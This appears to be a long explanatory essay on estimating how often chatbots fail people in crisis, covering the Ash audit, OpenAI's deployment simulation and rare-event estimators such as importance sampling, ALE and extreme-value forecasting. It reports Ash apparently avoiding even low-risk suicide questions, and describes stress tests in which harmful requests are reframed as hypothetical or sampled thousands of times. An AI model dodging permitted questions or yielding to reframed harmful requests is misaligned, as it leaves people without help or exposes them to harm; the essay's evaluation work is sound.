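Software engineers made the same argument decades before chatbots. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs and his colleagues introduced the operational profile in 1987 to make software tests resemble real use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and proposed that developers divide their effort among the system's functions accordingly. In a set of slides, Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone system in which an answered voice call to a customer without a pager had a probability of 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax call 0.15, with the probabilities of all the cases adding up to 1. If a tester draws test cases with those probabilities, the share that fail is an estimate of how often customers will meet a failure. A background paper in the National Academies'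 *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) argues that a model of use lets engineers apply statistics to decisions about further testing, release and maintenance, as well as generate random test cases.

The idea needs two changes before it fits a chatbot. A telephone system has a short list of functions, each with a known probability of use, but conversation has no such list, so the tester has to sample real messages instead. Allocating tests in proportion to use would also give crisis messages only about one test in 2,000. The tester therefore needs to look at crisis messages alone and measure how many of the people who write about suicide say so outright, how many hint, and how many bring it up late in a conversation about something else.

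A failure rate measured in real conversations applies only to the mix of users and messages in those conversations. If a chatbot becomes popular with teenagers, its failure rate can rise even if the model doesn't change.

### Finding the triggers and estimating what the filter missed

Reading random messages turns up too few triggers, so in practice the search has two stages. A filter, usually a classifier or a language model, first scans every message with its threshold set low, which catches most triggers but also produces many false flags. Reviewers then read a random sample of the flagged messages, mark the real triggers and check how the chatbot responded to each. They also read a random sample of the messages the filter did not flag, because any triggers it missed would otherwise be left out of the estimate.

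Suppose a tester has a million messages. The filter flags 20,000 of them, and another 30,000 score just below its threshold. The reviewers sample each group at a different rate:

| Group | Messages | Read by reviewers | Triggers found | Misses found | Estimated triggers | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 10,000 | 240 | 6 | 480 | 12 |
| Just below the threshold | 30,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
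| All others | 950,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 18,000 | 242 | 7 | 500 | 22 |

To scale up, the tester divides each count by the fraction of the group that reviewers read. They read half of the flagged messages, so 240 triggers become 480, and a tenth of the borderline ones, so 2 triggers become 20. In symbols, if group h has N messages, of which reviewers read n and find t triggers and m misses, then

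estimated miss rate = Σ (N m / n) ÷ Σ (N t / n),

with both sums running over the groups. Here that is 22/500, or 4.4%. The flagged messages alone would have given 2.5%, because the filter and the chatbot in this example both do badly on indirect wording.

Nearly half of the 22 estimated misses come from a single borderline message. If the reviewers had not drawn it, the estimated miss rate would have been 2.4%. The 950,000 remaining messages are a bigger worry. The reviewers found no triggers among 5,000 of them, but by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.06%. That would be 570 triggers, more than the filter found. To lower that limit to 50, the reviewers would have to read 57,000 of these messages and find no triggers, which would take about 160 hours at ten seconds each. That is a lot of work but possible, and a tester who skips it has measured the miss rate only on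 triggers that the filter can recognise.

### Slingshot AI's audit of Ash

The most detailed audit of this kind concerns Ash, a chatbot for mental health support whose maker, Slingshot AI, first published the results in January 2026. Ash has a two-part safeguard. The conversational model, which Slingshot trained on psychotherapy data and experts' annotations, is supposed to recognise risk and give crisis resources itself. A separate classifier reads only what the user writes. Within the classifier, a fast model flags anything possibly relevant, then a slower language model discards the false flags. When the classifier confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The banner can therefore appear while Ash carries on an ordinary conversation, for instance with someone describing suicidal thoughts from years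 ago.

Slingshot's researchers first reran four published test sets, repeating each prompt 100 times. One was McBain's set of 30 questions about suicide, graded by risk. Ash answered 11% of them directly, against 54% to 68% for three GPT-5 models. It answered only 5% of even the lowest-risk questions directly, and the researchers accept that it may be avoiding the subject indiscriminately. Another set, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, has 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave potentially harmful responses 6.2% of the time, against 17% to 52% for the six general-purpose models. On the ten self-harm prompts Ash's rate was 0.4%, but it rose to 10% after a follow-up message that gave an innocent reason for asking, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With only ten prompts, a 10% rate could mean that one prompt failed every time. The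 other two sets tested whether the models refused plainly unsafe requests, and whether they held firm over several turns when the user recast a request as hypothetical or academic.

The researchers audited 20,000 randomly chosen conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model judge, calibrated against psychologists' ratings, checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, with two reading each one and a third settling disagreements. They skipped conversations that the classifier had flagged because those users had already seen a banner.

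In September, the team sent a conversation to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. This produced more false flags than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the team required at least three. The change matters most for ambiguous cases. If the judge has a 50% chance of flagging a subtle hint on each reading, and the readings are independent, the September rule catches it 94% of the time and the December rule 31%. For a plainer case, which the judge flags on 90% of readings, the rates are almost 100% and 95%.

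The psychologists found no conversations in which a user at risk of suicide received no crisis resources. They did find three mentions of self-injury that drew neither a banner nor a referral from Ash. Slingshot's researchers report this as 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged, or 0.38%.

Some of those 800 were false alarms, so the miss rate among real cases is higher than 0.38%. In a further check, clinicians who could not see the judge's or the classifier's verdicts read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000 and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. Under the December rule, the judge had flagged all six and five others. If the same proportion held throughout, the 20,000 conversations contained about 200 real cases, and three misses would be 1.5% of them. Because this estimate is based on only six cases, the plausible range is wide, roughly 0.7% to 4%. It also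 excludes any misses that neither the judge nor the classifier caught.

Ash itself had given crisis resources in all six of the confirmed cases. From this the researchers derive an upper bound of 0.5% on failures, which is 3 divided by 600. That bounds the share of all conversations that contain a miss. Only about 1% of the conversations contained a trigger in the first place, so a product that missed every single one would have a failure rate of about 1% on this measure. The miss rate needs the number of confirmed triggers as its denominator, and with six of them and no misses the 95% upper bound is

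1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

Bounding the failure rate at 1% would take 299 confirmed triggers without a miss, and clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find that many. The random sample also provides little evidence about how many triggers the judge overlooks. Clinicians found none in the 589 conversations it had not flagged, but there could still be up to about 100 overlooked triggers in the full 20,000.

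The audit and the test sets are not directly comparable, so the difference between their results can't be credited to the classifier. The tests ran Ash's model alone, without the classifier, banner or closer monitoring, and most looked for harmful or overly direct answers. The audit covered the whole product and looked for missing crisis resources. If Ash had given a harmful answer while the banner was showing, the audit would have counted that conversation as a success. Users may also rarely write anything like the test prompts.

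The sample has gaps as well. People who agree to share their conversations may be less distressed, or trust the product more, than those who refuse. The researchers left out conversations of fewer than three messages, so the sample may miss people who wrote once, got a poor reply and gave up. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The transcripts are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't relabel them.

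The audit is still useful. It found three specific failures in real use, and it is good evidence that Ash does not routinely ignore people at risk. But it cannot show whether the miss rate is 1% or several per cent.

### OpenAI's estimate of change

OpenAI has far more traffic but has published much less about how it measures failures. In October 2025, it estimated that responses to suicide and self-harm that fell short of its desired behaviour had become 65% less frequent in real use. It attributed the fall to the updated GPT-5 and to other safeguards introduced around the same time, so the model's contribution is unknown. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many people still get a poor response.

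The estimate agrees well with OpenAI's hard test for the same subject, where the failure rate fell 61%, from 23% to 9%. In this case, at least, failures fell by a similar proportion in the designed test and in real use.

The estimate also depends on which conversations OpenAI's detector finds. OpenAI says in a footnote that it accepts some false flags to get useful recall, which is the share of unsafe conversations that the detector finds. The conversations it misses will bias an estimate of change if they improved more or less than the detected ones. Suppose there are 1,000 triggers, and the detector finds the 800 explicit ones but misses 200 indirect ones. The old model fails on 10% of the explicit triggers and the new one on 3.5%, while both fail on 30% of the indirect ones. Detected failures then drop from 80 to 28, which is the reported 65%, but total failures drop from 140 to 88, or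 37%.

Users' conversations also change even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under a single GPT-5 model than between successive models, though changes to system prompts during a deployment may explain some of this. Such shifts can easily affect a simple before-and-after comparison. OpenAI warned that later measurements may not be comparable with these measurements, and said that because the events are so rare, it does not rely on measurements of real use alone.

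### Privacy and access

Checking how a chatbot treats people in crisis requires a person or a program to read their messages. Users probably did not expect that, and some might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew, including people who have told nobody else. Slingshot's researchers used de-identified transcripts from users who had opted in, and an ethics board at New York University reviewed the study. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details with automatic tools, analysed only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and reported only totals.

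These protections leave some conversations unmeasured. The OpenAI samples exclude Temporary Chats, which a person might well choose for a conversation about suicide. They also exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

Privacy also keeps outsiders from checking the results. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually cannot share users' conversations with academics or safety organisations, so often only the company under scrutiny can see the most informative evidence. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published. They had newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared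 with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

WildChat is probably less useful for crisis messages. At the prevalence OpenAI estimated for its own traffic, 100,000 messages would include about 50 crisis messages. Even if the chatbot missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 6%. People who know that strangers will read their conversations probably also disclose less.

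### Finding failures before they reach anyone

The most serious objection to measuring real use is that it finds failures only after they have happened to someone, while a designed test finds them without involving real users. If a system misses 1% of real triggers, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 misses. The three people whose mentions of self-injury went unanswered had finished their conversations with Ash long before a psychologist read them.

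Williams and colleagues offer a partial answer called deployment simulation. They take recent conversations with the current model, pick a user's message at random from each, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it. Users never see these replies, so the developer can learn how the new model would respond to real triggers, in roughly their real proportions, before releasing it.

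In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI settled its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at that model's results in real use, but made its predictions for earlier models retrospectively. The paper reports that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of ten or more. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with seven for the hard prompts.

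The simulation's record on self-harm is more mixed. It predicted 6.2 unsafe responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 (actual 5.5), 1.3 for GPT-5.2 (actual 5.0) and 5.5 for GPT-5.4 (actual 3.7). A developer who trusted the GPT-5.2 prediction would have expected a large improvement, but the real rate fell only slightly. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rate as the previous model would have been slightly more accurate than the simulation. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and they expect to reduce those differences.

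Each simulated conversation also stops after one reply, and the earlier turns come from the older model, so the method cannot show a new model gradually leading a user into danger over fifty messages. Simulating several turns did not improve the predictions much in preliminary experiments, although those predictions pooled all kinds of failure. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use a feature that did not exist when they wrote them.

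OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to targeted tests. Unsafe help with self-harm, at about one response in 27,000, is common enough to measure. But if a tenth of those responses were replies to teenagers who only hint at self-harm, that kind of failure would occur about once in 270,000 responses, which is too rare to measure. For failures that rare, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations where failure is likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

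## The case for estimating how often one message fails when asked many times

Testers can also sample where failures are likely, and then correct for having done so, when they study the responses to a single message. A chatbot that gives a crisis line on a tester's first try may still leave it out once in 10,000 attempts, and the tester would almost certainly never see it fail. Supporters of estimating such small probabilities argue that one pass is very weak evidence, and that a tester can estimate the remaining risk without collecting 10,000 responses.

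The goal is to estimate q(x), the per-message failure probability from the miss rate formula. By the equation behind the rule of three, if a chatbot passes once on a message, the 95% upper bound on q(x) is 95%. A hundred passes with no failures lower the bound to about 3%, and about 30,000 lower it to 1 in 10,000. Reaching that level for a test set of 1,000 messages would take about 30 million responses, and a person or an automated grader would have to judge each one.

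Even a small failure probability matters when many people send the same message. If 20,000 people a week send the same short message, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 means about two failures every week.

### Repeating a request 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models with safety training. They first generated one response to each request using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next fragment of text. They then generated 10,000 responses to each request with ordinary random sampling, and a separate model judged which responses were harmful.

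| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B went from 5 failed requests to about 232. This means that 74% of requests failed at least once, not that 74% of responses were harmful. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attempts, so the last column roughly counts the requests whose failure probability is above 1 in 10,000.

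Mistakes by the judge could inflate the column. A judge that wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would flag 63% of the requests for a model that never failed. The judge flagged only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that such mistakes were much rarer, unless it misclassified Llama's refusals more often.

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, Llama failed on more.

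### Importance sampling

Counting failures this way took more than three million responses per model. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester samples responses to the same message from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often. The tester then weights each failure by how likely the tested model is to produce it.

Write M(y) for the probability that the tested model gives response y, R(y) for the probability that the proposal gives it, and h(y) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The per-message failure probability is the total probability of all the failing responses:

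q = Σ M(y) h(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by R(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

q = Σ R(y) × [M(y) / R(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw k responses from the proposal, y₁ to yₖ, and calculate

estimate of q = (1/k) Σ [M(yᵢ) / R(yᵢ)] h(yᵢ).

We can compute the weights M(y)/R(y) without knowing q. A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of a response, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Running the same text through both models gives M(y) and R(y).

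Suppose a model has two possible responses to a message. It includes the crisis line with probability 0.9999 and omits it with probability 0.0001. A tester who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Now suppose the tester samples from a proposal distribution that gives each response half the time. About 250 of the 500 responses will lack the crisis line, and each of those has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 4.5% of that value, and direct sampling would need five million responses to be as precise.

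The gains are smaller in practice because a real model can fail in very many wordings, each with its own weight. Angell and colleagues used a modified copy of the tested model as the proposal. The more often the copy fails, the more its wording tends to differ from the original's, which makes the weights uneven and the estimate less stable. They therefore mixed the copy with the original and used a tenth of the requests to choose the mixture.

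With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to the direct count from 10,000 samples. Overall, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked on small sets of leading questions for two faults that don't involve a harmful request, flattering the user and inventing facts.

The direct counts can't confirm the lowest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests that never failed in 10,000 attempts when they compared the two methods. One of their estimates, for a request to Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible count to check. Even 10 failures in 10,000 responses leave a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the failure rate.

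### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The more serious danger is a proposal that produces some kinds of failure often and others hardly ever. In this hypothetical example, the tested model fails in two ways:

| Response | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the crisis line | 99.9% | 49.99% | not needed |
| Apologises but gives no crisis line | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
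| Changes the subject | 0.09% | 0.01% | 9 |

The true failure probability is 0.1%. In 95% of runs of 500 responses, none of the responses sampled from the proposal changes the subject. In those runs, the tester sees about 250 failures with identical weights and reports a failure probability of 0.01%, which is a tenth of the true value even though the standard error is less than 5% of the estimate.

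In most of the remaining runs, one of the proposal's responses changes the subject. That response adds 9/500 to the estimate, raising it to about 1.8%, or 18 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all possible runs equals the true value, but every individual run is badly wrong. Sampling 500 responses directly from the tested model would have given about a third of the standard error.

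*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and explains why a common diagnostic, the effective sample size, can miss it. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how evenly the weights w are spread over the sampled failures. In the typical run above it is about 250, the maximum for 250 failures, because the responses that would have lowered it never appeared.

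*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports a real case involving models that occasionally write insecure code. For one task, a direct count found 21 failures, a rate of 0.012%. Two importance-sampling estimates were only 1.3% and 1.6% of that rate, and the upper ends of their 95% intervals were 2.0% and 2.6% of it. The batch used for the first estimate contained none of the failing programs from the direct count.

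Sampling a modest number of ordinary responses directly from the tested model can guard against the worst estimation errors. In the hypothetical example, 3,000 such responses would contain three failures on average, ten times as many as expected from the low estimate.

### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

A tester can also estimate a low failure rate by extrapolating from conditions where failures are common. Logit-path extrapolation, a method from 2026, does this with two versions of one model, the tested version and another that fails more often. A logit is the score from which a model calculates the probability of a possible next fragment of text. Combining the two versions' logits in different proportions produces a series of intermediate models. The tester counts failures at the proportions where they are common, plots the logarithm of the failure rate against the proportion,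 and extends the line to the tested model.

Suppose the failure rates at three successive settings are 32%, 8% and 2%. Each step divides the rate by four. If the tested model is four steps further on and the pattern holds, its predicted failure rate is 2%/256, or about 1 in 13,000. If each of those last four steps divided the rate by five instead, the true rate would be about 1 in 31,000.

Reichherzer and his co-authors first tried a similar extrapolation by hand, on a model that should compare secret codes without revealing information through how long the comparison takes. Both before and after the model was trained for this task, a sample of 2,000 responses typically contained no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell from such samples whether the training had helped. They then drew a line through four settings where failures were common, using 4,096 responses in all. The line's estimates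 for both versions were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, which had taken roughly 87 times as many responses. But the line stopped fitting just two settings above the ones they had chosen, and they attribute part of its success to luck.

One objection to such methods is that the path may make only some of the tested model's failures more common. In the example with two kinds of failure, a path that makes the apology more common but not the change of subject would yield a sample of almost entirely apologies. Even a perfectly straight line through those measurements would give an estimate of 0.01% for the tested model, so the tester would miss nine-tenths of the failures no matter how precisely they fitted the line.

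### Amplify, locate, estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues turned their trial into a procedure called ALE (amplify, locate, estimate), which requires only one batch of judged responses. ALE uses two versions of a model from different points in the model's safety training.

The first step, amplification, combines the two versions' probabilities to produce a range of models that fail more often. A number α marks each model's position in this range. In the running example, α is −1 for the trained model and 0 for the model before training, and failures become more common as α rises.

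The second step chooses the best value of α at which to measure failures. If α is too low, there are no failures to count, and if it is too high, nearly every response fails and the curve flattens out. ALE generates a few responses at each setting and, without judging them, calculates how far their probabilities have moved from those under the model at α = 0. From this it infers the rough shape of the failure curve and picks a point just before the bend. In the running example, it chose α = 4.5.

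The third step estimates the failure rate and its slope from a single batch at that point. Let P(α) be the total probability of all failing responses:

P(α) = Σ M_α(y), summed over failing responses y.

Differentiating the logarithm of this sum gives a convenient result. The slope of ln P(α) equals the average slope of ln M_α(y) among the failing responses that the model produces at that setting. Both versions' token probabilities are already available, so the tester can calculate this slope for each failure and take the mean, s. If α* is the chosen point and β is the position of the model of interest, the estimate is

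ln P(β) ≈ ln P(α*) + (β − α*) s.

In the running example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. The trained model is 5.5 units away. With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. With a slope of 1.3, it would be about 1 in 10,500, so a small error in the slope can triple the estimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. They included only rates for which direct counting had found at least five failures. Twenty-nine of the rates came from very short pieces of code, where the failure usually takes a single form. The other 12 came from longer functions that can fail in several ways, and these accounted for two of the four estimates that were off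 by more than a factor of three.

The longer functions test the objection about unamplified failures. In the four cases where the amplified batch contained the smallest share of the actual failing programs, ALE's line was closer to the direct count than importance sampling was. Three of the line's estimates were within about a third of the count, but the fourth was only 12% of it. Where the batch contained nearly all the failing programs, importance sampling did better, and one of the line's estimates was five times too high.

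Some of the line's success may be coincidence. In the case where importance sampling gave 1.3% of the direct count, the line gave 131% from the same batch. The importance sampling result suggests that the kinds of failure in that batch made up only about 1% of the tested model's failures. If so, the line greatly overestimated how common those kinds were and came close to the total by chance. ALE reports both estimates, and a hundredfold gap between them is a reason not to rely on either. But a small gap doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. In the case where the line gave 12% of the direct count, importance sampling gave 4%, so both were far too low.

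### Changing how the samples are drawn

Weighted ensemble sampling works without a proposal distribution. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses from the tested model in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy responses in the sparse groups and discard some from the crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses seem to be heading for failure, the method can replace them with 500 copies that together still carry a weight of 1%.

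The estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the responses, but poor sorting increases the number of samples needed. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Sorting first by the model's internal activity and later by the judge's score needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Sorting by the judge's score throughout needed more than twice as many, probably because the judge can tell little from the opening of a story.

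The method did better on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. In three categories, with 1,024 samples per estimate, its average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the direct counts, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. These failures occurred between 0.25% and 4% of the time, much more often than the failures that make direct sampling impractical.

Weighted ensemble sampling also gives more accurate estimates when the tester changes the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate more than sixfold, and rejudged the existing samples. Two methods that rely on proposals gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals targeted the old definition. The weighted ensemble estimates were within 15% of the true rate. A tester who at first counted only dangerous advice as a failure could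 likewise rejudge the same responses to include replies without a helpline number.

Yang and colleagues also use a proposal but train it differently. Their method, iterative unalignment, adjusts a copy of the model to make the rare event more common and penalizes the copy if it departs too far from the original's probabilities. The method needs no examples of the event, only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, so testers can use it for failures too rare for them to have seen.

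They tested it on more than 300 events, most of them the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Such events are far simpler than a safety failure, but their true probabilities can be calculated accurately down to 1 in a billion. For 60 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the truth, on average. Direct sampling with 128 responses would almost always give an estimate of zero. The method's advantage over direct sampling shrank for more complex events. When a text had to contain three words in any order, training the proposal was worth the extra computation for only the rarest of five events.

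Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use another method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a response short, generate a new ending and accept or reject it, favouring unusual results and later correcting for that bias. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

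### Scoring the estimators

The error measure can determine which estimator looks best. Squared relative error, a common choice, penalizes underestimates lightly. An estimate of zero has an error of 1 however large the true probability is, while an estimate three times too high has an error of 4, so a method that always returns zero ranks above one that always overestimates threefold.

Yang and colleagues instead measure error as the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate/truth), so an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both have an error of 1. They report the 95th percentile of this error across repeated runs. An estimate of zero has infinite error, which clearly marks it as a failure but makes it hard to compare methods that sometimes return zero.

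Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. If q is the true probability and e the estimate, the score is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−c) dt, from t = q to t = e.

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when e is zero. The exponent c sets how heavily the score penalises underestimates relative to overestimates, and values above about 1.5 penalise underestimates more. With c = 2 and a negligible ε, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the penalty for one ten times too high.

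Parulekar and Liu studied how often random inputs made small models produce a given word, which is a different problem from resampling one message. Their own estimator usually performed best when the scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, but a rival that tended to overestimate could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more. For crisis messages, underestimating the failure rate could lead a developer to release an unsafe system, while overestimating it would mainly cause extra work, so a heavier penalty for underestimates seems right.

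### Applying the methods to crisis referral

These studies, all of open models, measured harmful answers, insecure code, toxic or unreadable stories, flattery, invented facts and the appearance of particular words. None measured whether a model refers someone to a crisis line.

Failing to refer someone is an omission, which makes its frequency harder to estimate in some ways. A reply can leave out the crisis line while offering sympathy, changing the subject, answering a factual question or suggesting a walk. A proposal distribution that often produces one of these failures may rarely produce the others, and importance sampling then gives estimates that are precise but much too low. Unfinished replies are also hard to judge, because the crisis line may come in the last sentence. Weighted ensemble sampling would therefore have little basis for choosing which unfinished replies to pursue, unless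 the model's internal activity showed early whether a referral was coming.

Long responses add to the difficulty because a response's weight is a product over all its fragments, so small differences compound. If the tested model and the proposal differ by 2% in the same direction on every fragment, the weight of a 300-fragment response changes by a factor of about 380. Yang and colleagues tested texts of 10 to 50 fragments, and Reichherzer and colleagues tested short pieces of code. Angell and colleagues studied single messages to models that don't reason before answering, though they explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations.

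ALE could still suit a developer that has trained a model to make referrals. The developer would have versions from before and after the training, and the earlier one presumably omits the crisis line more often. The method would be most useful for plainly worded messages that the model almost always handles well. If the model fails to respond to a hint of suicidal thinking 5% of the time, a few hundred ordinary responses are enough to measure that rate without ALE.

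Outside testers have less access to the model. The method from Angell and colleagues requires its weights, and ALE requires the full token probabilities of two versions. Someone testing a commercial chatbot through its website sees only the text of the replies. They can send the same message thousands of times and count the failures, but these estimators were meant to avoid that much sampling.

The estimates also leave out any safeguard layer. If a classifier takes only the user's message as input and always returns the same result for it, a crisis banner will appear either every time that message is sent or never. The model's failure probability is the same as the product's only if the banner never appears.

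Even an accurate estimate applies to only one wording. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They combined estimates for many requests to predict the risk from untested ones.

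## The case for forecasting failures across millions of different messages

Nobody has tested most of the messages a chatbot will receive, and the worst of a million messages will almost certainly cause failures more often than the worst of a thousand. Supporters of forecasting argue that the worst message's failure rate rises regularly enough with the number of messages to be projected. If the worst message in every hundred causes a failure 0.2% of the time and the worst in every thousand does so 1.7% of the time, a tester can estimate the rate for the worst in a million. The estimate can come from a small test, even one in which the chatbot never failed when given each message once.

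### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the main method in February 2025. The tester first estimates q, the per-message failure probability, for every message in the test, either by sampling many responses or with one of the estimators for single messages. Each q then becomes a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

using natural logarithms. A higher failure probability gives a higher score: 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%.

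Let S(ψ) be the share of messages that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Each equal step up in score then makes messages rarer by the same factor. The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores by least squares and extends it. The score that one message in n exceeds is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 triggers. The highest failure probability is 1.7% and the tenth highest is 0.24%, which give scores of −1.4 and −1.8, and the eight between them lie close to a straight line. About one trigger in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth, so a tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.4 to the score. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

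| One trigger in | Score | Failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | 0.24% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.6 | 16% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.2 | 29% | forecast |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the ten worst triggers would see no failures 94% of the time, and would have no hint that a worse trigger might cause a failure nearly a third of the time.

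The forecast depends on very few numbers. If the highest probability had been 2.5% and the tenth highest still 0.24%, a line through the two would give 44% for one trigger in a million, compared with 16% if the highest had been 1.1%.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three families of distribution, whatever the individual values look like. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution,

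S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. At high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is very nearly ε, so log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers add computation. Looking through more messages for a failure resembles adding computation to a search. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but whether it fits is a matter for experiment.

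### What the line can forecast

The table shows the worst-message risk, which is the highest failure probability among n messages. The same line gives the share of messages above a chosen threshold. In the example, the chatbot fails more than 10% of the time on one trigger in 26,000, or about 38 in a million.

A developer may also want the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n messages gets one response:

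1 − Π (1 − qᵢ), with the product running over the n messages.

The total risk can be high even when no single message is very likely to cause a failure. If the line in the example held for all triggers, not just the worst, 10,000 of them would produce at least one failure about 77% of the time, although the worst of them would typically cause a failure only about 7% of the time.

For a product as large as ChatGPT, at least one failure a week is practically certain, so the expected number of failures is more informative than the chance of any failure. If 1.2 million people each send one trigger a week, the example gives about 170 failures. About a quarter of them would come from triggers worse than the one-in-1,000 level that the test could reach.

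### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents, using a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests. For four Anthropic models, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among another 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability. In most of the work, a failure meant that the model produced one fixed harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate without sampling.

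They compared the line with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to treating −log q as log-normal. A log error of 1 in this table means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average log error, straight line | Average log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-message risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
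| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

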